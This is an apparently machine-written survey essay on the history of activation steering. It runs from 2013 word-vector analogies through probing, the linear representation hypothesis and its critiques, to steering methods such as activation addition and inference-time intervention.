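# From word-embedding analogies to activation steering: what was inherited and what was rediscovered

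## Words, model states and directions as vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. This shifts the output toward some concept, such as positive sentiment or the topic of weddings. The idea that a vector can stand for a concept goes back at least to 2013, when Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* that a neural network's vectors for single words could solve analogies by addition and subtraction. For example, king minus man plus woman came out very close to queen. A few years later, researchers began probing models, which means training a small classifier to detect some property from a model's internal state. Word analogies, probing and steering all treat a concept as a direction in a space with hundreds or thousands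 of dimensions, though nearly all of the mathematics they share also works in two dimensions.

### How a word gets its vector

A word embedding is a fixed list of numbers, or vector, that a program learns for each word from the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the best-known such program, word2vec, in two versions. One version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it. The other, called skip-gram, takes a single word and predicts which words appear near it. Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the words to be predicted.

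Skip-gram gives each word $w$ two vectors: an input vector $v_w$, which people later use as the embedding, and an output vector $v'_w$, which represents the word in its role as somebody else's neighbour. The probability that word $o$ appears near word $w$ depends on the dot product of the two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results):

$$p(o \mid w) = \frac{\exp(v'_o \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{u} \exp(v'_u \cdot v_w)}$$

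The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can contain millions of words, at every training step. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced it with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real pair of neighbours, the program draws between two and twenty random words, depending on the amount of text, and learns to tell the real neighbour from the random ones. Each step raises the dot product of the real pair and lowers the dot products of the pairs made with random words.

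Training puts similar words close together. "Coffee" and "tea" both appear near "cup", "drink" and "hot", so training pushes both toward a high dot product with the same output vectors, and the simplest way to achieve that is for their own vectors to point in the same direction. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) also describes the vectors of words with similar contexts as converging. It is less obvious why *differences* between vectors should mean anything, since they are not an explicit part of the training task.

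### Cosine similarity and the offset rule

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. Take four invented word vectors in two dimensions: man (1, 0), woman (1, 1), king (4, 0) and queen (4, 1). Man and king have a cosine similarity of 1, although king is four times as long. The similarity is 0.71 for man and woman and 0.97 for king and queen. Both pairs differ by the same vector, (0, 1), but adding it to man changes the direction much more than adding it to king, because man is shorter.

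The offset rule works on that step. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", compute $y = b - a + c$ and return the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to $y$. For "man is to woman as king is to what?":

$$y = (1,1) - (1,0) + (4,0) = (4,1)$$

Queen lies exactly at that point. With real embeddings, no word lies exactly at $y$, so we search for the nearest word. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues excluded the question's words from that search. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig also scaled every vector to length one before doing the arithmetic. The toy example skips this step because, in two dimensions, it would put man and king at the same point.

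The rule rests on the assumption that all pairs of words that share a relation differ by roughly the same vector. Apple minus apples, for example, should be about the same as car minus cars or family minus families. That shared offset is the earliest form of what people now call a semantic direction.

The toy example is unrealistic in giving gender its own axis. In a learned embedding, the individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Toy Models of Superposition*. One could multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix and undo the multiplication in the next step of the network, and the model would behave identically with completely different coordinates. So anyone who wants a gender direction has to construct it, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

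The same freedom is a problem for cosine similarity. If we stretch the second axis of the toy example tenfold, so that woman becomes (1, 10) and queen (4, 10), and the next step of the network shrinks it again, the predictions stay the same and woman − man + king still equals queen. But the cosine similarity of man and woman drops from 0.71 to 0.10. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved a version of this for the last layer of a language model and concluded that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary angles there to carry meaning. They instead measure angles with what they call the causal inner product, which puts two concepts at right angles whenever each can vary without the other, as a word's language and gender can.

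### From word vectors to activations

Modern language models are transformers, which start out much like word2vec. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up one learned vector for each. Each layer then computes something from the current vector at each token and adds the result to that vector. One part of the layer, attention, also brings in information from other tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

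The vector at a given token and layer is an activation, also called a hidden state. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers and computes a new vector for each token at every layer.

Unlike a word embedding, an activation depends on context. "Bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or money, and "bad" has the same embedding even in "not too bad actually", an example from Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that, in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single fixed vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variation in a word's activations. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*,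 found that models store part of a passage's sentiment even at its commas, which have no sentiment of their own.

Activations also feed later computation, whereas the 2013 analogies were arithmetic on a finished table of word vectors, and no model used the result. If a researcher changes an activation in layer 10, every later layer computes from the changed vector, and attention carries the change to later tokens. This makes steering possible, but it also makes the effects harder to predict. As Braun points out, a change in a middle layer passes through many non-linear steps before the model outputs a word.

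### Reading, writing and removing

Suppose $v$ is a direction of length one that represents a concept, and $h$ is an activation. Researchers do three things with such a pair. As an example, let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$.

Reading means taking the dot product:

$$v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$$

The result is the probe score, which measures how far the activation extends along the direction. A probe is a simple classifier that uses this score to label the activation, for example as "positive" whenever the score is above some threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, named the tool and compared it to a thermometer. They trained their probes separately from the network so that probing could not affect it. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block.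 Later layers cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself does, but they can make that information easier for a linear probe to read. A property can be fully present and still be very hard to read, as a lion is in the bytes of an image file.

Writing means adding a multiple of the direction, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. With $\alpha = 3$:

$$(2,1) + 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)$$

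The probe score of the new vector is 5, which is 3 more than before. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that adding $\alpha v$ raises the score by $\alpha \|v\|^2$. This increase equals $\alpha$ when $v$ has length 1, but if $v$ had length 2, the same $\alpha$ would raise the score by 12. Steering strengths from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the vectors have the same length. A vector added in this way is called a steering vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) builds one by subtracting the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for the prompt "Love". Two inputs like these, which differ in one intended property, are called a contrast pair.

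The arithmetic guarantees that the score goes up, but whether the model's behaviour changes depends on the later layers. A large $\alpha$ can also push the activation into regions that never occurred in training.

Removing means subtracting whatever the activation has along $v$, so that $h$ becomes $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$:

$$(2,1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The probe score is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Using $-v$ instead of $v$ would remove the same component. A later layer can write along $v$ again, so experimenters often repeat the subtraction at every layer and every token, as Arditi and colleagues did in 2024. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) applies this procedure to a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion. Removing that direction made three models worse at classifying sentiment. Removing random directions of the same size, a control for the damage that any deletion might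 do, lowered performance by at most 0.88 percentage points.

All of these operations have side effects when directions overlap. Suppose a second concept has the direction $u = (1, 0)$, whose cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.6. The state $h$ starts with a $u$-score of 2. Adding $3v$ raises this score to 3.8, and removing $v$ lowers it to 0.8, though neither operation is meant to change it. Only scores along directions at right angles to $v$ stay the same. Braun calls the overlap entanglement and illustrates it with gender and occupation in word embeddings, a problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2016.

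Tigges and colleagues carried out all three operations with sentiment. They used five methods to build directions from activations on positive and negative adjectives in template movie reviews. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had pairwise cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. They read sentiment by projecting activations onto the direction. In phrases such as "don't doubt it", the score at the negated word was usually negative at first and turned positive by the tenth layer, a change that a fixed word vector cannot represent. They wrote sentiment by adding increasingly large negative multiples of the direction while a model continued a glowing film review. The continuations grew steadily more hostile but stayed mostly coherent. They removed sentiment by deleting the direction while a model classified real reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy.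 Deleting the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Why should any of this work? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which in its informal form holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their vector spaces. Elhage and colleagues popularised the name in 2022 and cited the king and queen arithmetic as evidence. On their account an activation is a sum,

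$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$$

where each $W_i$ is the direction of one feature and each $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. "Linear" applies only to this last step. Working out from a text whether its tone is sarcastic can take any amount of non-linear computation, and the hypothesis concerns only how the network stores the answer. One reason to expect such storage is that each layer begins with a linear operation, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has a direction.

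Park and colleagues pointed out that people mean at least three things by the hypothesis: that word pairs such as king and queen share an offset, that a linear probe can read the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. These three claims are not obviously connected, but Park and colleagues proved that the causal inner product links them at the model's last layer, for concepts that come as pairs of opposites. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the formal treatment to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

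The hypothesis also has a weak form, that *some* features have directions, and a strong form, that all features do. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is almost impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want each claim to name its model, layer, feature and data. They counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

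### Timeline

- 2013: Mikolov, Yih and Zweig; Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues; Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues
- 2016: Bolukbasi and colleagues; Alain and Bengio
- 2019: *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*
- 2021: Elhage, Nanda and colleagues
- 2022: Elhage, Hume and colleagues
- 2023: Turner and colleagues; Tigges and colleagues; Park, Choe and Veitch
- 2024: Arditi and colleagues
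- 2025: Park, Choe and colleagues; Braun
- 2026: *Nine Emotion Centroids*; Lee and colleagues; *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*

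## Three readings of the history

There are at least three ways to read the history that runs from word analogies to steering. Perhaps the researchers who began studying the insides of language models around 2021 repeated work that computational linguists had already done. Perhaps the analogies were an early sign of a general fact about neural networks, which later researchers extended and explained. Or perhaps researchers in both periods found an operation on vectors that worked, and mistook its success for proof of how a model represents meaning. Short names for these readings are rediscovery, cumulative advance and underdetermination. (Evidence underdetermines a theory when rival theories fit it equally well.)

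### Rediscovery

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, make the case for rediscovery. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer the computations inside a neural network, began with image classifiers, and they agree that it was new there. But they argue that in language it continued a field that computational linguists had been building since about 2016.

Saphra and Wiegreffe present their evidence method by method. Soon after word2vec appeared, critics noticed that some attractive properties of word vectors had little to do with how models behaved when they used those vectors. By 2017 there was also evidence that word vectors cluster in a narrow cone and that their geometry depends heavily on word frequency. Saphra and Wiegreffe think these criticisms still apply to current methods that compare vectors by similarity.

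Probing has a similar history. Early probing papers often lacked proper baselines, and in poorly designed experiments a probe could seem to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Linguists responded by measuring how complex a probe had to be, or by restricting probes to simple geometric maps. Many recent papers train linear probes on language models again, and the same objections apply. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Two groups used it on neural networks in 2020, but a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper.

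Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the arguments are repeating as well as the tools. Linguists had already argued about whether a property that can be read from an activation has any effect on the output, whether to look for simple features or complex subnetworks, and how powerful a probe can be before it learns the task itself instead of revealing what the model had learned. If rediscovery is the right reading, the problem is more than missing citations, because a 2019 objection to probes applies just as well to a 2024 probe, whether or not the people who trained it know the objection.

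### Cumulative advance

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presents the history as one of progress. It shows word-vector arithmetic next to examples from image models, including one that learned to separate the parts of objects without labels. It also mentions a neuron that tracked sentiment in a model trained only to predict the text of reviews, and human chess concepts inside networks trained to play chess. On this view, king − man + woman was an early case of neural networks' general tendency to organise themselves around meaningful concepts that nobody explicitly taught them, rather than a quirk of word2vec.

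Later work added what the word vectors lacked, starting with context. To find a direction for truthfulness, Zou and colleagues put a statement into a template prompting the model to consider the statement's truthfulness, and record the activation at the last token. They compute the differences between pairs of these activations and take the direction along which the differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

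Zou and colleagues tested their truthfulness direction on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Three sizes of the LLaMA-2 chat model averaged 32% when the researchers took the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Prompting the models to rate each answer's truthfulness in words raised the average to 47%. Choosing answers by the truthfulness direction raised it to 57–61%, depending on which of three sources supplied the examples. Because the three sources gave similar results, the researchers concluded that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth.

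The second addition was intervention. Zou and colleagues accept that reading a concept from activations shows only a correlation, and they list three further kinds of experiment:

- manipulation, which strengthens or suppresses the activity to see whether behaviour changes
- termination, which removes it to see whether the model needs it
- recovery, which removes the concept and then puts the activity back, to see whether that is enough to restore performance

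The analogies of 2013 could not go beyond correlation. Zou and colleagues mostly ran correlation and manipulation experiments themselves.

The third addition was theory. A language model turns its last layer's activation $h$ into word probabilities by the same formula as skip-gram, with an output vector $u$ for each word. So for any text $x$:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{queen} \mid x)}{p(\text{king} \mid x)} = h \cdot (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

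The right-hand side is a probe score whose direction is a word offset of the kind Mikolov and colleagues used for analogies. If the offsets for all male–female pairs differ only in length, one direction serves as a probe for all of them.

Park and colleagues checked this on LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them from an analogy test set. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the offsets of the concept's word pairs lined up with their common direction much better than the offsets of random pairs did. They also turned the offsets into steering vectors, after correcting for the way output vectors spread across the vocabulary. For the prompt "Long live the", adding more and more of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the top prediction and pushed "king" out of the top five. The odds of "King" against "king" stayed about the same, so the vector changed gender but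 not capitalisation. In a 2025 follow-up, they estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts arranged in a hierarchy, such as kinds of animal.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why the offsets exist in word vectors, and calls the analogies the "natural precursor" of linear structure in large language models. In its model, every word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute multiplies the chance that two words appear together by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so changing one attribute shifts a word's vector by the same amount whatever its other attributes are, as the offset rule requires. For language models, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces linear structure to the way models learn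 to predict the next token. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, presents the whole sequence as a series of "theoretical and empirical breakthroughs".

### Underdetermination

At least one contributor to that theory was unsure what it was about. In *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch (2023) called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom". He had wanted to find out whether it was true, but soon gave that up and tried to work out what it meant.

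Lee and colleagues go further and argue that "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, is testable and has failed, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Such counterexamples don't refute the weak form, but Lee and colleagues see two obstacles to building a case for it from positive results. First, a result about one feature is weak evidence about another, even when the two share a name. "Gender" meant turning "king" into "queen" in one study and biased assumptions about a nurse in another. Second, the models keep changing, so evidence from earlier models may not apply to later ones.

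Statistical tests don't solve this problem. A test might reject the hypothesis that a model's vectors are random draws from a normal distribution, but many structures other than concept directions would also lead to that result.

The choice of feature can by itself determine whether probes find a linear representation. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours" reached 99% accuracy in the fourth of seven layers, while those trained to distinguish black pieces from white reached only 62% to 75%. The lower accuracy alone would look like evidence against a linear representation.

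Their proposed definition therefore fixes the model, the location $l$ inside it, the feature $f$ and the distribution of texts $D$. It also separates two claims that the literature tends to run together. One is about formation, meaning whether a linear readout can recover the feature. Write $h_l(x)$ for the activation at location $l$ on text $x$, and $y_f(x)$ for the feature's true value. The feature is linearly represented if there are a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ such that

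$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\ell_f\big(W h_l(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $\ell_f$ measures the error of a prediction and $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. If $\ell_f$ counts wrong classifications, the left-hand side is just the probe's error rate. The other claim is about use. It holds if a specified change to the activation changes the model's output in the way that a real change in the feature would.

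A statement in this form can be wrong. For example, "A linear probe at layer 15 of this model classifies the sentiment of these reviews with at most 5% error" is false if no such probe exists. But the statement covers very little. Success at layer 15 doesn't imply success at layer 16, on other texts or in next year's model, and Lee and colleagues list as an open problem why some combinations work and others don't.

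This also weakens the theoretical part of the case for cumulative advance. The proofs by Park and colleagues, and those in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, cover only the last layer. Experimenters usually find that probing and steering work best near the middle, for example at the 15th of 28 layers, so the proofs don't justify steering there. Lee and colleagues call the hypothesis a slogan when the feature and layer aren't specified, and they apply the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase "not even wrong" to claims that rest on it in that form.

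Yao, Li and Liu make a more mathematical objection in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. The "group" is the set of coordinate changes we agree to treat as describing the same thing differently, like switching from miles to kilometres. Different versions of the hypothesis concern different kinds of object, which behave differently when the coordinates change.

Suppose an offset between two words and a probe are both the list (1, 1). Their dot product is 2 and their cosine similarity is 1. If the second axis is stretched tenfold, the offset becomes (1, 10), and the probe must become (1, 0.1) to give each word the same score as before. The dot product is still 2, but the cosine similarity falls to 0.20. So whether a probe and a steering vector "point the same way" depends on the coordinates, unless there is a reason to prefer a particular way of measuring angles. Software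 stores both as lists of numbers, which makes it easy to compare them or swap one for the other without noticing the difference.

Yao and colleagues distinguish four versions, in which a concept is a displacement between vectors, a linear readout, one term in the sum that makes up an activation, or a subspace that may have several dimensions. Evidence for one version doesn't automatically support another. Their main example is the work of Arditi and colleagues on refusal, the tendency of chat models to turn down harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector from the difference between average activations. Its length mattered when they added it to activations, but when they removed it, only the line it lies on mattered. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues think that concluding there is a single refusal direction goes beyond what either experiment established.

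Yao and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles inside that model are facts about it. They agree, but reply that anyone making a more general claim must show that the angles persist across training runs, which researchers rarely do. The second objection is that the proposal only relabels assumptions people already make. They reply that it can make a vague dispute precise, and point to an argument over the work of Park and colleagues. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the right angles and polytopes (many-sided shapes) that Park and colleagues found among concept vectors show up practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly at right angles. The dispute is then about which way of measuring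 angles, if any, makes a right angle informative.

Other papers divide the hypothesis in related ways. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a model represents features linearly from the claim that a later layer can also read them linearly. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier may separate two classes even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

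Underdetermination may not be permanent, though. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers the version of the hypothesis in which an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It proves that if the data contain a rich enough variety of combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation perfectly must use at least twice as many directions for some activations. If its assumptions hold in real models, the data would favour one dictionary over its smaller rivals, which is more than critics of the hypothesis usually grant.

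### Where the readings meet and part

These readings overlap a good deal. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that reasoning with word analogies clearly influenced steering vectors, and they credit the newer community with making the field popular. They also quote Yonatan Belinkov, a specialist in probing, who called the work of Zou and colleagues important but complained in the same post that it ignored about five years of research on the same topics. Park and colleagues supply much of the theory behind the cumulative-advance reading, but their proof that training does not determine how to measure angles is also a premise of the underdetermination reading. Lee and colleagues accept individual findings as observations about particular models.

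So one can consistently think that researchers reinvented several methods, improved them by adding interventions, and still haven't shown that models store concepts as directions. The readings differ, at least in emphasis, on seven more specific questions.

- How did the technique travel from word pairs to steering? If the advance was cumulative, there should be a traceable line. Turner and colleagues do cite word2vec, but next to work on image generators, where adding a vector could produce a smile. They also say that another team developed a similar steering method independently.
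- Does success show a consistent direction? Zou and colleagues treat agreement between different sets of examples as evidence that it does. But *AutoLexSteer* (2026) notes that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended concept, so a vector may work partly for the wrong reason.
- Does removing a direction remove the concept? It should, if the direction is all there is to the concept. A concept that a model also stores in some non-linear way could survive. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones.
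- Can one direction stand for one meaning? Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the move from neurons to directions was partly an attempt to escape that. For rediscovery, the question is whether the problem simply came along.
- Is a property that one can read from activations also one that the model uses? Nobody on any side thinks this follows automatically. The disagreement is over how far interventions have closed the gap, and over who thought of them first, since some linguists were already checking probes with interventions in 2018.
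- Where does the linearity come from? Korchinski and colleagues derive it from word statistics. If the same cause operates in large language models, the analogies really were a precursor. If some of the geometry comes from the researchers' own measurements, as the critics of Park and colleagues suspect, that part tells us nothing about how the models store concepts.
- Were the early findings forgotten? Rediscovery depends on this more than the other readings do, and citations alone can't settle it. A paper can cite the analogies of 2013 and still leave out the criticisms that followed.

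## How the technique passed from word pairs to steering

If steering grew out of word analogies, we should be able to follow the procedure from one experiment to the next. Each version requires deciding which examples to contrast, how to turn them into a single vector, where to add that vector, and what counts as success. Contrasting examples by subtraction is older than neural word vectors, but adding the result to a language model while it runs is much more recent and came partly from work that had little to do with analogies.

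### Analogies before 2013

In 1973 the psychologists David Rumelhart and Adele Abrahamson described solving an analogy as completing a parallelogram. They used a three-dimensional map of animals that Nancy Henley had built from people's judgements of how alike the animals were. The dimensions roughly matched size, ferocity and resemblance to humans. They took c + b − a as the ideal answer to an analogy, as the offset rule does. They predicted that people would choose an available answer more often the closer it lay to that point, and in their experiments people mostly did. So the rule existed as a theory of human reasoning forty years before word2vec, but a map made from people's judgements could cover only a small vocabulary.

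Latent semantic analysis, which Deerwester and colleagues introduced in 1990, builds such a map from text. It counts how often each word occurs in each document, then compresses the table until perhaps a few hundred numbers per word remain. Peter Turney, meanwhile, worked on relational similarity, meaning how alike two pairs of words are in the relation between their members (mason and stone, say, against carpenter and wood). Mikolov, Yih and Zweig noted in 2013 that their own score resembles a measure Turney had published the year before. The resemblance is easy to see if all word vectors have length one. With $y = x_b - x_a + x_c$ as before, the score of a candidate answer $d$ is

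$$\cos(y, x_d) = \frac{x_b \cdot x_d + x_c \cdot x_d - x_a \cdot x_d}{\|y\|}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the offset rule picks a word that is similar to b and c but dissimilar to a. Turney's measure favors the same combination. What was new in 2013 was that the vectors came from a neural network trained only to predict words. The parallelogram and the way of scoring it were older.

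### The experiment of 2013

The network was recurrent, which means that it reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. At word $t$ it computes

$$s(t) = f\big(U\,w(t) + W\,s(t-1)\big)$$

Here $w(t)$ selects the column of the matrix $U$ that is the current word's vector. The term $W s(t-1)$ adds the summary of the earlier words, and $f$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1. A further matrix turns $s(t)$ into a prediction of the next word. Mikolov and colleagues took their word vectors from $U$, not from $s(t)$. In today's terms $s(t)$ is an activation, so the network that produced the analogies already contained the kind of object that steering would later modify.

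They trained the network on 320 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of 82,000. To build the test, they took the 100 most frequent words in a newspaper corpus from each of four categories (comparatives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base-form verbs) and matched each word with five others from its category. Asking every question in both directions gave 1,000 questions for each of eight grammatical relations. A typical question was "see is to saw as return is to what?" Random guesses would be right a small fraction of one percent of the time.

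The best vectors, a 1,600-dimensional composite of several networks, reached 39.6% accuracy, while latent semantic analysis, trained on the same text, reached 16.5% at best. Part of that gap comes from size, since latent semantic analysis did best with 320 dimensions, but the network's vectors still reached 28.5% at that size. Accuracy also varied widely by question type. For the best vectors, it was 62% on verb questions, 29% on noun questions and 24% on adjective questions.

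All of these questions concern grammar. To test meaning, Mikolov and colleagues used an existing set of 69 relations, such as that between a class and its members (clothing and shirt). The task was to rank word pairs by how well they fit a relation, given three or four example pairs. They scored each candidate pair against every example pair separately and averaged the scores. Their ranking correlated only weakly with the reference ranking, at 0.275, but the best earlier system had reached 0.230. Nearly all later methods average the offsets themselves to get one vector per relation, which Mikolov and colleagues never did.

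### From looking up an answer to generating one

Two years later, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) applied the arithmetic to images. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, they trained a network to turn a list of 100 random numbers into a picture and, citing king − man + woman as a precedent, asked whether those lists had the same structure as word vectors. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), a tutorial, describes the best-known example, in which man with glasses − man without glasses + woman without glasses gives a woman with glasses.

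Radford and colleagues changed two things. First, using a single picture for each of the three terms gave unstable results, so they averaged the vectors of three pictures per term, which made the results consistent. Second, their network turned the sum into a new picture, whereas the 2013 program used the sum as a query and returned the nearest existing word. The smiling faces that Turner and colleagues cite came from later work of this kind.

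A second experiment in the same 2015 paper looks even more like current practice, because it used a classifier to find a concept in a network's activations and then removed the concept to change the output. Radford and colleagues marked 52 windows in pictures of bedrooms and trained a linear classifier to recognise, from activations near the end of the generator, whether a spot belonged to a window. They then switched off the 200 channels to which the classifier gave positive weight. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place.

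In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which use a linear classifier's weights as a direction. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, along with random pictures, and trains the classifier to tell their activations apart at some layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", the user calculates how fast the zebra score $z$ would rise if the activation $h$ moved slightly along $v$, which is the dot product $\nabla_h z \cdot v$. The final measure is the share of zebra pictures for which this number is positive. The dot product predicts how adding a very small multiple of $v$ to $h$ would change the zebra score, though the method doesn't perform that addition.

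Dathathri and colleagues brought interventions of this kind to language models in 2020 with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM). At each new token, PPLM uses a separate classifier to score how well the text fits an attribute such as positive sentiment. It then computes a small change to the model's activations that would raise the score, and applies it before picking the token. The method works but is slow. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues trace the idea of perturbing activations to such methods and point out that they need repeated forward and backward passes through the model.

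The link between PPLM and a fixed steering vector is a short calculation. Suppose a linear probe reads the activation $h$ directly and gives the attribute the probability $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The change that raises $\log p$ fastest is

$$\nabla_h \log p = (1 - p)\,\theta$$

This always points along $\theta$, whatever the text. So if the classifier is linear and sits at the layer we want to change, we can add a multiple of $\theta$ instead of searching at every token.

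### Steering vectors, 2022 to 2023

The name comes from Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, although their vectors at first stood for whole sentences instead of concepts. They wanted to know whether a language model with frozen weights could be made to produce any given sentence by adding one vector $z$ to its activations. For a sentence of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, they started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent:

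$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z)$$

With the smallest GPT-2 model, this worked almost perfectly when they added the vector in layer 6 or 7 of 12. Overlap with the target sentence, scored from 0 to 100, was 100 in both layers, 34 at the token embeddings and 7 just before the output. Results like these are one reason later experimenters looked first at the middle layers.

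Subramani and colleagues then treated the sentence vectors much as earlier researchers had treated word vectors. They averaged the vectors of 100 positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for 100 negative ones, and added multiples of the difference to the vector of a new sentence. At 1.5 times the difference, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the opposite direction, "the taste is excellent!" passed through a stretch of repeated words before it became "the taste is unpleasant." The method transferred sentiment about as well as several models built for the purpose, but every new sentence needed its own optimisation.

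Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, dropped the optimisation. It pads the two prompts of a contrast pair, $p_+$ and $p_-$, to the same number of tokens and subtracts their activations at layer $l$:

$$h_A = h^l(p_+) - h^l(p_-)$$

This gives one difference vector for each token position. When the model reads a user's prompt, the experimenter multiplies these vectors by a coefficient $c$, adds them at chosen positions and lets the remaining layers run. For example, Turner and colleagues contrasted "I talk about weddings constantly" with "I do not talk about weddings constantly". With the resulting vectors added, the model continued a prompt about going up to a friend with text about an episode of a programme called "Wedding Season".

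Turner and colleagues tried a wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2 XL. It worked even at the first layer, was most effective at the sixth, and weakened in later layers. At its best, more than 90% of the continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. They describe the middle layers as the most effective, but the sixth of 48 is quite early, so the preference for the middle is at most a rule of thumb. Other topics were harder to steer toward. With a coefficient of 2, most of the single-word topics they tried became 5 to 20% more frequent, though "art" was an exception. In a later revision of the paper, steering lowered a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 on OPT, while making the text somewhat less fluent, and from 0.114 to 0.108 on LLaMA-3.

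Li and colleagues reached a similar method from the side of probing. Their data came from TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions they split into 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer. Each attention layer consists of many parallel units called heads, and they trained a separate probe on the output of every head. Most heads told them little. The best one, in the 14th layer of LLaMA-7B, let a probe separate true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. They kept the 48 best heads and shifted the output of each one, at every new token, by

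$$\alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

where $\theta_h$ is the direction for head $h$, $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Measuring the shift in standard deviations is a sensible idea, since it adapts to heads whose activations differ in size.

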